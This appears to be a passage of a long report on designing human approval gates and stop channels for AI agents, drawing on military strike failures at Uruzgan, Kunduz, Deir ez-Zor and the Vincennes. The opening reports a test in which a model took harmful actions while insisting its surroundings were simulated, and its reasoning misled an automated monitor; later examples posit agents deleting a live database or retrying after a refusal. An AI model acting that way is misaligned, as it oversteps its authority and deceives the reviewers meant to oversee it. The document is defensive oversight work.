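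Anthropic then showed separate copies of the same model the evidence one piece at a time, without the history. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of a real system in only about 1% of its steps. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers asked the copies directly whether the evidence was real, but nobody asked the model during the test. Anthropic also has some doubt that the model's stated belief was entirely genuine. Still, the gap is very large, and it resembles the one between a Kabul analyst who had followed the car all day and a newcomer shown a single clip.

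The model's reasoning could mislead a reviewer too. When Anthropic later tested a new automated monitor on the incident, the monitor missed it because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated. Other safeguards would have caught the incident, and Anthropic's newer models showed less of this bias. A company that uses an AI reviewer should have it judge the proposed action and the original records before it reads the proposer's reasoning. The company can also show a fresh copy of the model one piece of evidence at a time and ask a neutral question, such as "What is the most likely explanation for this?" A copy may share the proposer's other mistakes, so this doesn't replace a reviewer with different information.

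Recognising a problem did not reliably stop the model either. In one experiment, researchers strengthened the evidence that the surroundings were real, and the share of runs in which the model said so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% when given three steps earlier. The gate's software should therefore check the cancelling conditions immediately before the action and block it if one applies, whatever the agent has written about them.

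## Passing doubts from one stage to the next

A reviewer who finds evidence against a proposal still has to get it to the person who decides. In Afghanistan in 2010, video analysts in Florida reported children beside some vehicles that US soldiers wanted to attack. Three hours later, helicopter crews who had heard nothing about children destroyed the vehicles.

### Who was watching in Uruzgan

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, a US special forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to search for a bomb factory. Their radios picked up Taliban messages calling fighters together for an attack, and a gunship spotted vehicles a few miles to the north. Holder (2021), in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, points out that the only link between the vehicles and the messages was that both were in the area. But the team's air controller,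 who spoke to the aircraft on behalf of the ground commander, immediately called the vehicles "bad" and said the team would have to work on getting "enough to engage".

The gunship's sensors could not show who was on board, so a Predator drone took over. Its crew in Nevada included a pilot, a camera operator and an intelligence coordinator. The analysts in Florida watched the same video and typed what they saw into a chat room. Staff at special operations headquarters in Kandahar and Bagram had the video too.

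The ground commander, who would decide on the strike, had neither the video nor the chat. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), he chose not to carry a portable receiver, partly because he expected analysts with a ten-foot colour screen to watch the video for him. The drone crew did not know that he had no picture. An analyst's observation could reach the commander only after the analyst texted it to the coordinator, the coordinator told the pilot, and the pilot radioed the controller.

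### How the word "child" changed

Major General Timothy McHale led the Army's investigation, which runs to about 2,000 pages. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* draws on it to reconstruct the morning, and Holder reprints parts of the radio transcript. Between them they show what happened to one observation:

| Time | Relay | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5:36 to 5:38 a.m. | Analysts to drone crew | "at least one child", then "two children" |
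| 5:38 | Pilot to air controller | "two possible children" |
| 7:38 | Pilot to air controller | 21 military-aged males, no females, "two possible children" |
| Moments later, after the controller asked about their age | Pilot to air controller | "potential adolescents", "early teens" |
| By 7:40 | Pilot to air controller | "Only one adolescent" |
| Before the strike | Briefing to helicopter crews | 21 military-aged males and at least three weapons |

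Dead Wild Roses' *Murder, by the numbers* (2015) reports that nobody told the helicopter crews in the strike about adolescents or children.

When the first report of a child came in, the camera operator swore and doubted that children would be out at that hour. The pilot complained that the analysts should have said "possible child", and then added "possible" himself. He told McHale that the crew added the word when it was unsure of an analyst's report. That could be a reasonable habit, because the video was poor and nobody in Nevada had seen a child.

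But the crew was less cautious about signs of hostility. Within minutes of finding the vehicles, the pilot had reported "definite tactical movement". At 5:40 the analysts wrote that a man had helped a child into one of the cars. A minute later the pilot, without consulting them, radioed that he had seen the "potential use of human shields". He may have been describing the same event.

At 7:39 the analysts also conceded that "adolescents" was right. Holder observes that only the description of what was on the road changed in those two minutes. The controller said he would pass the ages on to the commander, and added that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was "just as dangerous". The analysts had reported a child helping to load a car, not holding a weapon.

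It is unclear what the commander heard. McHale found that the crew had led him to believe the vehicles held only armed insurgents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). Yet the controller beside him had heard "possible children" twice. The transcript published by Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) covers the drone crew's conversation and radio traffic, so it doesn't show which word the controller used with the commander.

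### Doubts that never reached the commander

By 7:10 the vehicles had turned west, away from Khod. The controller wondered whether they were leaving or trying to flank the team by circling round to attack from the side. The lead analyst wrote to the drone crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving, then added that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". The coordinator replied that passing jets had scared the vehicles off their course. The pilot never relayed the analyst's view. He told McHale that assuming a flanking move was the safest choice for the soldiers on the ground.

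The second lost doubt came from a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who reached the Kandahar operations centre shortly after 8 a.m. He asked how far the vehicles were from the team, and a sergeant measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan advised that there were not enough grounds for an air strike. The vehicles were moving away, he saw no hostile act or intent, and he thought anyone the analysts could recognise as a child on such poor video must be fairly young. The staff at Kandahar agreed to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles.

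The ground commander knew nothing about this plan. His team had probably switched off its satellite radio to save the battery. He insisted he had told Kandahar he was about to order a strike, sometime between 8:20 and 8:30, but investigators found no record of the message. An officer on duty at Kandahar said the staff would have stopped the strike if they had known.

Even the request for helicopters changed as it was passed along. The commander had asked for them as a precaution, using an informal label that special forces had invented for such requests. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become the standard call for troops already in a fight. While flying there, one crew described trucks with "heavy weapons", although the drone crew had not seen any such weapons.

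The helicopters attacked at about 8:46. Somebody watching reported women in the wreckage within six minutes, and the first report of children came within 25. Holder writes that the passengers were unarmed. The first US count was 15 or 16 dead, while village elders named 23. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. Four officers received reprimands, and two junior officers a milder admonishment.

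McHale blamed the drone crew for not passing on assessments "that could have prevented the strike", and the headquarters for not giving the commander evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. Holder thinks better communication would not have been enough. In his view, everyone involved was working to satisfy the conditions for a lawful strike, so they reinterpreted anything that conflicted with them. He notes that McHale criticised the pilot's rewording but not the controller's argument that a child could count as a fighter.

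The record supports both explanations. The analyst's message about flanking and the lawyer's advice never arrived, but the report of children did reach the controller, who explained it away. An approval gate therefore has to deliver a doubt and require the recipient to address it.

The analysts reported no women, so passing on their reports perfectly would still not have revealed that women were present. The camera mostly followed the leading pickup, which carried only men, while the women and children were in the other two vehicles.

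### The aid convoy in Gaza

On 1 April 2024, the failure was in the other direction, and information from headquarters did not reach the people who fired. World Central Kitchen, a food charity, was moving aid from a jetty in Gaza to a warehouse. It had given an Israeli liaison office the planned route, a list of vehicles, and staff details with photographs. The office approved the plan and sent it to Southern Command, the Israeli headquarters responsible for Gaza.

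Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin reviewed the case for the Australian Government after an Australian citizen died. According to his report, *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), the main military order dealt mostly with the jetty. The convoy's movements were in a separate annex, which Southern Command distributed some hours later. Those details never reached the brigade or the drone operator.

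On the road, a local guard on one of the trucks fired into the air, and brigade staff concluded that Hamas had hijacked the convoy. They asked the liaison office about the armed men. The office tried to contact the convoy, then the charity's headquarters in the United States, which eventually reached a colleague in Gaza over WhatsApp. He replied that the guards had "fake guns". These exchanges seem to have continued after the first missile hit.

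Higher command had also clearly refused to let brigade staff strike the escort vehicles outside the warehouse, because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander then banned further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night. When the escort vehicles drove off, the brigade staff decided the situation had changed and they could now attack, although a strike in that zone needed the division commander's approval. The guards they had identified as gunmen had left in a different car.

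Three strikes in about four minutes killed seven people working for the charity. The brigade broke Israel's own rules of engagement by hitting the second and third vehicles without making a new identification. The convoy had left its approved route, but Israeli investigators discovered this only later, so it played no part in the decision.

Israel's military called the strikes a grave mistake, dismissed two officers from their posts and reprimanded three others. The charity called the strikes a direct attack and asked for an impartial international investigation. Binskin concluded that the military had not knowingly attacked the charity. He saw the full drone video but without sound, and had no power to compel evidence.

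### Showing the original beside the summary

Suppose an AI agent at a water company proposes to raise the pressure in a main overnight. A technician checks the proposal and writes, "Possible crack at the Mill Street joint. I heard hissing on Tuesday but haven't dug it up." A second AI model summarizes the file for the duty manager as "Minor maintenance note; pressure within the pipe's rating." The pressure may well be within the rating, but the manager won't learn that the pipe could be cracked.

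The gate should show the technician's own sentences next to the summary, with the evidence for them, such as a recording of the hissing. The software should copy both directly from her entry, as it does the dates and origins of facts.

Original evidence alone can also mislead a reviewer who isn't trained to read it. Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the headquarters at Bagram, saw the Uruzgan video, became convinced that the vehicles were closing in on Khod, and pressed Kandahar for a strike. He had not looked at a map and had missed a symbol on the screen that showed the vehicles heading south-west. The duty manager might likewise hear nothing unusual in the recording, so the specialist's exact words should stay beside it.

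### Recording uncertainty where later stages can't edit it

Hedges are easy to lose in a summary because the sentence still reads well without them. The technician should therefore record how sure she is in a separate field, with a few fixed choices such as "saw it", "inferred it" and "unsure". The software displays her choice at every later stage. If she leaves the field blank, it displays "certainty not stated", so that nobody assumes she was sure.

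Only the technician can revise her entry, and the software keeps the earlier version with the time and reason for the change. Anyone who disagrees adds a separate entry. With such a record, the controller in Uruzgan would have seen that the analysts reported two children and that the pilot had not seen any. He would also have seen that the analysts settled on "adolescents" only after the drone crew had proposed it.

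The same rule has to cover claims in favour of the action. The pilot's claim of "definite tactical movement" would have needed an entry showing that he had inferred this and what he had inferred it from. Labels need care as well. McHale recommended that the military drop the term "military-aged male" because people had come to hear it as "enemy".

### Sending every objection to the last approver

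If four people in a row each pass on a doubt 80% of the time, only about 41% of doubts reach the end (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). Even at 95% each, almost a fifth are lost. The gate can avoid these losses by sending each objection straight to the last approver as well as to the next stage. Neither the proposer nor any reviewer along the way should be able to remove it. Staff outside the formal chain need a way to add objections too. Otherwise, their warnings may end up in a tool that the decision makers never open, as the analyst's note about the school in Minab did.

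A refusal should be passed on in the same way. If the duty manager rejects a pressure of 6 bar and the agent proposes 5.8 an hour later, the software should send the new proposal to the same manager and show the earlier refusal with it. The agent may argue that the situation has changed, but it shouldn't decide that the refusal no longer applies.

The last approver then has to answer each objection in writing, with more than "Noted," before the gate releases the action. For the water main, the manager might write, "A crew inspected the joint at 4 p.m. and found it dry," and attach the crew's report. If there is time, the technician should see the answer first. If she thinks it misses her point, the proposal goes to someone more senior.

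Writing an answer down makes some weak reasoning easier to spot. The controller's remark about a child with a weapon sounded like a reply to the analysts, but if it had been written down, a reader would have asked which child had the weapon. An approver determined to go ahead can still write a bad answer, but the objector and any later investigator will be able to read it.

### Keeping the extra reading manageable

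All this gives the last approver more to read. Suppose the duty manager receives 40 proposals a shift and each complete file takes 15 minutes to read. Reading every file would take ten hours. If the manager first screens each proposal for two minutes, and then reads the complete files only for five whose objections require it, the total falls to about two hours and 35 minutes.

The first screen should show the objections and uncertain facts, then the summary, with the complete file one click away. Each objection can include its most important piece of evidence, such as ten seconds of a recording, which the person who objected should choose.

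Objections also have to be short. The form could have fields for the fact in doubt, why it matters and what check would settle it. When several people raise the same point, the software can group their entries under one heading, keeping the original words, so that the manager answers only once. Comments that need no answer can go in the file, but the writer of each comment, not the proposer, should decide whether it needs one.

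AI reviewers need a stricter limit, because a model can produce thirty objections as easily as one. The company could require written answers to the two objections each model ranks as most serious and keep the rest on file. If those two are often trivial while a serious objection is ranked lower, the company should change how the model ranks them before raising the limit.

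## Tying approval to the exact action and stopping when communications fail

Even when an approver decides well, the people or software carrying out the decision can do something else. On 3 October 2015, a US special forces commander in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, approved an attack on a building that the Taliban reportedly held. The aircraft instead fired on a hospital about 400 metres away, killing 42 people.

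### How the gunship found the wrong building

Taliban fighters had seized most of Kunduz five days earlier. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), or Doctors Without Borders, ran a trauma hospital there. On 29 September, MSF sent the hospital's coordinates to several US and NATO offices, and the hospital was on the US no-strike list.

A small US team had been fighting beside Afghan troops for days. On the night of 2 October the Afghans planned to clear the former headquarters of the country's intelligence service, and the US commander agreed to have an aircraft ready to support them. He could not see the headquarters or the hospital from his position. His air controller had a broken video receiver and was on his first mission, according to The Washington Times (2016), which examined the investigation files.

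The attack times in the table come from U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*. Campbell (2015), who commanded US forces in Afghanistan at the time, described most of the earlier steps in *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*.

| When | What happened | Check that was possible |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | An AC-130 gunship left 69 minutes early for a different emergency, without a briefing or the no-strike list | Read the protected sites to the crew by radio after diverting them to Kunduz |
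| In flight | The satellite link failed, so the crew could not send video or receive messages | Ask the crew whether the emailed no-strike list had arrived |
| Arrival | After an apparent missile attack, the gunship circled about eight miles away, where its sensors placed the coordinates in an open field | Hold fire until someone could explain why there was no building |
| Search | The crew looked for a large building near the field that fitted a spoken description, and chose the hospital | Ask whether the controller could see the target |
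| Closer orbit | The same coordinates now led to the right building | Compare them with the coordinates of the building in view |
| 2:07 a.m. | The crew sent the hospital's coordinates to headquarters at Bagram and said it was about to fire | Look up the coordinates in the no-strike list |
| 2:08 | The crew opened fire | Pause after the first rounds and ask the Afghan troops what they had hit |
| 2:19 | MSF staff began calling US officials | Order a pause while finding out who was firing |
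| About 2:38 | The commander halted the strike | |

The crew had time for these checks. According to *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of U.S. Department of Defense training slides, the crew watched the hospital for more than an hour and saw several people walking about but no obvious weapons.

One crew member nearly prevented the attack. When the television sensor operator re-entered the coordinates, his camera moved to the intelligence headquarters, and he told the crew that the coordinates led to a different compound. Air Force Times (2016) reports that the navigator answered only "Copy", did not pass the information on, and asked for a description instead. The crew went back to watching the hospital.

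The crew also asked the controller more than once to confirm the target, and he answered "affirm". He had never seen the building and was relaying what Afghan soldiers had told him, but the crew did not know that he couldn't see it. The description fitted the hospital fairly well, including its T-shaped main building. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, told reporters that even the number of people outside and their positions were about the same, according to NPR's *Pentagon Report Says Airstrike On Afghan Hospital Wasn't A War Crime*.

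The controller and the crew agreed on a description, but each had a different building in mind. The commander had the correct coordinates but never asked the crew to read out the coordinates of the building they were circling.

Investigators also found that the commander lacked the authority to order this strike in these circumstances. The controller had told the crew to attack anyone running away, and the crew hit the main building and then fired on groups of people as they fled. According to the investigation report, quoted by the American Society of International Law, neither the ground team nor the crew had identified the hospital as a lawful target, so it "should have been presumed to be a civilian compound".

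### How long it took to stop

Published figures for the delay after the first warning range from eight to about 20 minutes, mostly because the counts start and end at different points. Campbell counted 17 minutes, from a call that an officer at Bagram took at 2:20 until commanders understood the mistake at 2:37, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Attack On MSF Hospital A 'Tragic But Avoidable Accident,' Pentagon Finds*. U.S. Central Command counted 19 minutes, from the first call at 2:19 to the halt at about 2:38, rounded to 20 in the training slides. The Washington Times puts the missed chance to stop at 22 minutes into the attack, which leaves eight minutes of firing. By then the warning may have reached someone who could act on it.

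The accounts also differ on how the firing ended. Campbell said the gunship had already stopped by the time commanders understood the mistake. Central Command's later summary says the commander on the ground halted the strike. If Campbell was right, the calls from the hospital may not have shortened the attack.

MSF says the attack lasted more than an hour, not half an hour. It based its review on satellite images, emails, phone records and interviews with staff. None of the official summaries explains the difference. A longer attack would probably mean a longer delay after the first warning.

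After the military released its report in April 2016, MSF asked who was responsible for calling off an aircraft that had lost essential communications over a densely populated area, and why that person did not do so. The military had disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, and MSF asked how this would deter future violations. The lead investigators came from outside Afghanistan but were all US generals, and MSF wanted an independent inquiry by an international fact-finding commission.

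US investigators counted at least 30 dead. MSF later raised the figure to 42, including 14 of its staff.

### A warning on hold in Syria

On 17 September 2016, coalition aircraft spent an hour bombing what their planners took for an Islamic State camp near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. The fighters there were most likely on the Syrian government's side. Analysts had wrongly labelled a vehicle two days earlier, and when it drove into the camp, confirmation bias contributed heavily to the misidentification of the camp, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. Investigators could confirm only 15 deaths from aerial video. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that a Syrian monitoring group counted 84.

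The coalition and Russia, Syria's ally, had a telephone line for preventing accidents. That day the coalition used it to announce a strike in advance for the first time, but the caller gave a point nine kilometres south of the airfield instead of nine kilometres south of the city. The Russians therefore expected the bombs to fall about three kilometres from the real target. According to Air Force Times (2016), this may be why they raised no concerns.

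At 14:25, half an hour after the first strike, a Russian officer called to say that the coalition was hitting Syrian troops. The usual American contact was on the other side of the base, and the Russians would not give the message to the colonel who had answered. Getting the contact to the phone took 27 minutes, during which the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes, according to NPR's *Pentagon Finds Human Errors Led To Strikes On Syrian Government-Aligned Troops* (2016). U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) describes the halt as immediate once the message was delivered, but the times NPR quotes leave four minutes between the message and the end of the strikes.

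In Kunduz, the warning reached US officials who did not know whose aircraft was firing. At Deir ez-Zor, the person who answered the phone was in the operations centre running the strike, but the caller withheld the warning.

### Approving one exact action

Suppose an AI agent proposes to delete an old test copy of a company's orders database, and a manager approves. Someone then moves the copy, so the address in the approval no longer works. The agent searches for a large orders database and deletes the one it finds, which is the live database that customers are using.

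To prevent this, the approval should specify the exact command, the database's unique ID, the account the agent will use, and the hours in which it may act. The gate's software can turn this text into a fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly change if even one character does. Just before the deletion, the software recalculates the code from the instruction the agent is about to run. If the two codes differ, the approval lapses. Each approval should also work only once.

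The coordinates from the ground were correct, but the crew matched them to the wrong building, so a fingerprint alone would not have saved the hospital. The software therefore also has to read the identification number of the database it has connected to and compare it with the approved one. If there is no database at the approved address, the action stops. The agent can look for the missing copy, but deleting whatever it finds requires a new approval.

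People who confirm a target should state its coordinates or number, because someone thinking of the wrong building could also say "affirm."

The situation around a target can also change. If the manager approved the deletion because nobody had used the database for a year, a new login should cancel the approval. The software should check for new logins just before acting, along with the other conditions that cancel an approval.

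Requiring a new approval for every trivial change would waste the manager's time. For a payment in a foreign currency, the manager could allow for exchange rates by approving "up to $48,200" instead of $48,000, but the recipient's account should not be allowed to change. Permission to delete a database "and related files" is too loose, like the instruction in Kunduz to fire on anyone who ran.

### Blocking the action when a link fails

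The gunship lost video, email and text messages but kept its radio. Staff at Bagram assumed the mission was going well, and nobody seems to have asked whether a radio was enough for a night attack in a city. An organisation should decide in advance which links an action requires, and block the action from starting if any of them is down. For the database deletion, the required links might be those to the approver, the list of protected databases, the log and the stop control.

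The sender of a message also needs to know that it arrived. A ground commander emailed the no-strike list to the gunship, but nobody radioed the crew to ask whether they had received it. The gate should block the action until the receiving system confirms that it has the current list.

During a long action, the software can keep testing its link to the stop control. For example, the stop control could send a signal every ten seconds, and the software could halt the deletion after missing three in a row. The deletion would then continue for only about half a minute after the link breaks.

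Communications failures will block an action less often if it depends less on the link. After Kunduz, the military began loading the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off, according to U.S. Central Command's *CENTCOM releases investigation into airstrike on Doctors Without Borders trauma center* (2016). An agent's software can likewise keep its own copy of the list of protected databases. The copy needs an expiry date, like any other fact the gate relies on.

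A no-strike list can fail if someone has to remember to check it. Staff at Bagram had access to the list and received the hospital's coordinates a minute before the attack, but did not notice that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Campbell noted that the military had no single system for checking proposed targets against the list. Software can make this comparison every time in less than a second.

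### A stop channel that reaches the action

A stop channel is the route by which a warning halts an action that has already begun. The two strikes lost time at different stages:

| Stage | Kunduz | Deir ez-Zor |
|---|---|---|
| First attack to first warning | 11 minutes | 30 minutes |
| First warning to someone who understood it and could stop the attack | About 18 minutes | 27 minutes |
| From then to the end of the attack | At most about a minute | 4 minutes |

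The damage a delay causes depends on how fast the action runs. In Kunduz, 19 minutes passed between the first warning and the halt. An agent that deletes 50 records a second would delete 57,000 in that time. If someone stopped it within ten seconds, it would delete at most 500.

The longest delay in Kunduz came from checking whether the warning was true. According to the U.S. Department of Defense slides, such reports "must be verified and confirmed". That is reasonable because a false report could deprive soldiers of air support, but the crew could have held its fire while staff checked.

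A short calculation shows when a pause is worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *H* the harm per minute of continuing a mistaken action, and *C* the cost per minute of pausing a correct one. Pausing is better when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, or *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If continuing a mistaken deletion does 50 times as much harm as pausing a correct one, the company should pause whenever the warning has more than about a 2% chance of being right. It can then investigate while the deletion is on hold.

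The person who receives a warning must also be able to find the action responsible. The company could keep a live list of everything its agents are doing, what each action affects and how to stop it. When a customer reports that orders are disappearing, the employee on duty can check the list for whatever is changing the orders database and stop it. If several actions might be responsible, the employee should pause them all.

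The stop control should cut off the agent's access to the database directly. Messaging the agent to stop is less reliable, because it may be in the middle of a step or may misunderstand. Anyone on duty should be able to stop an action, but restarting it should require the original approver. People outside the company who could be harmed by a mistake also need a way to reach the person on duty. After Kunduz, the military gave MSF's leaders direct contact details for its command centre in Afghanistan.

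Staff should rehearse all this with a harmless action, including at 3 a.m. and when the usual contact is away. A rehearsal might have exposed the problem with the telephone line before the Deir ez-Zor strike. By November 2016 the coalition had changed how it used the line so that whoever was available would get urgent warnings sooner.

Each rehearsal should measure the time from the warning until the action stops. The slowest result matters more than the average. If nine rehearsals take 30 seconds each and the tenth takes 20 minutes, the average is about two and a half minutes, but in a real incident an agent could keep doing damage for 20 minutes.

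### Running large actions in parts

The gunship's crew fired 211 rounds and received no reports from the ground while firing. The ground team assumed the rounds were hitting the intelligence headquarters and was waiting for the crew to report the damage. After the first few rounds, the controller could have asked the Afghan soldiers whether anything had hit the building they were trying to clear. MSF has asked how many warnings those soldiers gave the Americans during the attack.

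An agent that has to delete two million old customer records could start with 100, continue with 10,000, and then delete the rest in larger batches. The first batch should be small enough that the company could replace the records if deleting them was a mistake. Between batches, someone should check that the website still works and that customers aren't complaining. The agent's report of success is weak evidence, because the agent may have chosen the wrong records and deleted them as planned.

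The pause has to be long enough for a problem to appear. If the records are needed only for monthly bills, ten minutes without complaints is weak evidence that nobody needs them. The company could instead hide the database for a month before deleting it, and restore it if anybody needs it.

Some actions, such as a payment that the recipient needs in full, can't run in parts. The software can still do a trial run first, which lists everything the action would change without changing it. Other actions are dangerous to stop halfway. If an agent is moving customers' accounts to a new system, a halt could leave an account in neither place. The plan should mark safe stopping points close enough together that the agent can stop soon after a warning.

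### When blocking an action can cost lives

Blocking an action can also kill people. The gunship left without its briefing because troops had reported being in a fight, and waiting for complete information could have left them without help. A soldier in Kunduz told investigators that the team made its decisions "to keep Americans from getting killed", according to The Washington Times.

This is a good reason for taking off early, but a poor one for skipping the later checks. The gunship was no longer needed for the first emergency when it was sent to Kunduz. Staff at Bagram believed the soldiers in Kunduz needed immediate protection, and the training slides describe sporadic heavy fire on their position, while MSF says US troops were not directly under fire. Even if the staff were right, hitting the wrong building protected nobody. The crew had watched the hospital for over an hour, and comparing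 two sets of coordinates by radio would have taken perhaps a minute.

In some cases, a system should act by default when communications fail. A hospital ventilator that loses its network connection should keep the patient breathing on the last approved settings. A boiler's relief valve should open when the pressure becomes dangerous, whether or not an operator answers. In both cases, doing nothing would soon cause serious harm, and the response is limited, chosen by people in advance, and doesn't depend on the missing information. The ventilator should not accept new settings from an AI agent while it is disconnected, because that would be a new action that nobody could check or stop.

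Deleting a database almost never meets these conditions. A strike to defend soldiers is a harder case because both a mistake and a delay can kill. If the crew had seen armed men closing in on the US team, waiting for the satellite link to come back could have been the worse choice. Even then, the crew could have compared coordinates by radio and paused after the first rounds to ask what it had hit. A rule for such emergencies should list the checks that remain compulsory when a link is down, and whoever writes it should test whether a crew or an operator can finish them in time.

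Besides keeping a deputy on call, an organisation can make blocking less disruptive by giving each approver a second connection. Letting the agent act alone whenever the link fails would be quicker to arrange, but then nobody would check its proposals when it is most likely to be missing information.

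## Giving reviewers enough time and attention

Reviewers can run short of time because one decision is urgent or because too many proposals arrive at once. For an urgent decision, the reviewer should be free of other work and able to see the few facts that matter. If there are too many proposals, the solution is more reviewers, fewer proposals or a queue.

### Seven minutes aboard the USS Vincennes

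On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighter jets. The plane was on its usual route to Dubai, which passed close to the ship. The ship's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry behind the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The ship's Aegis system, a combination of radar and computers that tracks many aircraft at once, had recorded its sensor data and the buttons the crew pressed. Fogarty could therefore compare the recording with what people in the control room had reported:

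| Time before the order to fire | Recorded by the ship's system | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | An aircraft climbing away from Bandar Abbas | "Unknown, assumed enemy" |
| About 4 minutes | A transponder code that any aircraft might use | A second code, linked to Iranian F-14s |
| Last 20 to 30 seconds | Climbing through about 12,000 feet | Descending towards the ship |
| After the missiles hit | Hit at 13,500 feet | Hit while diving at 7,800 feet |

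Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he gave the order to fire. General George Crist, then head of Central Command, thought the real decision took less than a minute.

The F-14 label probably came from a mistake with the equipment that reads transponder codes. An operator aimed it at the airport and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so it may have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor also missed the flight when checking the airline schedule. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else questioned the label.

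The reports of a descent are harder to explain, because the display of the petty officer who made them would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress who is already convinced of a story unconsciously changes new data to fit it. The petty officer believed that an F-14 was attacking, and attacking aircraft descend. Fogarty also considered a simpler explanation, that the petty officer, in the excitement, had confused the altitude with the range, which was falling.

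Neither error would have mattered much if somebody had checked the altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air threats had the same readout at his console but didn't look. He later told investigators, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers was busy with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and he had ordered a turn so sharp that loose equipment flew across the control room. The large screens he relied on couldn't show altitude.

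The frigate Sides was about 18 miles away and not in the gunfight. Its captain noticed that the aircraft was at 11,000 feet, judged it no threat to his ship, and turned his attention elsewhere. Two of his crew thought the aircraft was an airliner and remembered telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who didn't remember being told.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was approaching and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe argued that Rogers had no other responsible choice given what he believed. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew, though it faulted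 one officer for passing on information he had not verified.

Crowe explained in the investigation that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. It had the correct altitude, but the crew had to read it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) goes further than the investigation by saying that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification.

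### Handling one urgent decision

Suppose an AI agent at a water company proposes cutting off a district's supply because chlorine in the main seems to be approaching a dangerous level. The duty manager has five minutes to decide, while a burst pipe is flooding a street.

Somebody else should take over the burst pipe. The results for two-person crews in the flight experiment suggest that having a colleague watch the chlorine reading while doing other work is a poor substitute. If nobody is free, the company has too few people on duty for the emergencies it expects its agents to raise.

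The gate should show the reading and its direction in large type, taken straight from the sensor, such as "4.1 mg per litre, falling for six minutes". Crowe recommended something similar for Aegis after he visited a mock-up and found that a captain had to keep looking back and forth between displays. Before approving, the manager should read the number aloud or type it in. That takes about ten seconds and makes it harder to act on what a colleague shouted.

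Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check something. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, but he waited more than a minute longer and received the false reports of a descent during that delay. The water company should therefore decide beforehand what to check, such as a second chlorine sensor downstream, if there is a spare minute. It should also rehearse with alarms sounding and other work going on. After the shootdown, Crist suggested that the Navy include stress and overload in its battle simulations.

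### A thousand targets in a day

The US campaign against Iran hit more than 1,000 targets on its first day. It reached over 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to a White House total that Klare cites. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools had cut some work from hours or days to seconds but humans would always make the final decisions, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

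Suppose 20 reviewers are on duty at all times, about as many people as in the Army targeting cell that used Maven. If they work without breaks or interruptions, they have 28,800 minutes a day between them, or 28.8 minutes for each of 1,000 proposals. If three reviewers must check every proposal, each has 9.6 minutes to read the file, compare it with other sources and decide.

Without review times, outsiders can't tell from the number of strikes whether reviewers spent a minute or an hour on most targets. Staff may have checked many of the first day's targets in the months before the war, although commanders reportedly bypassed warnings that the target list needed another check.

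### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim about review times concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that helped identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. Reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. They did this even though they knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

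The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. Chatham House quotes the military as calling such systems "merely tools for analysts". Kahn and colleagues also think the reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required.

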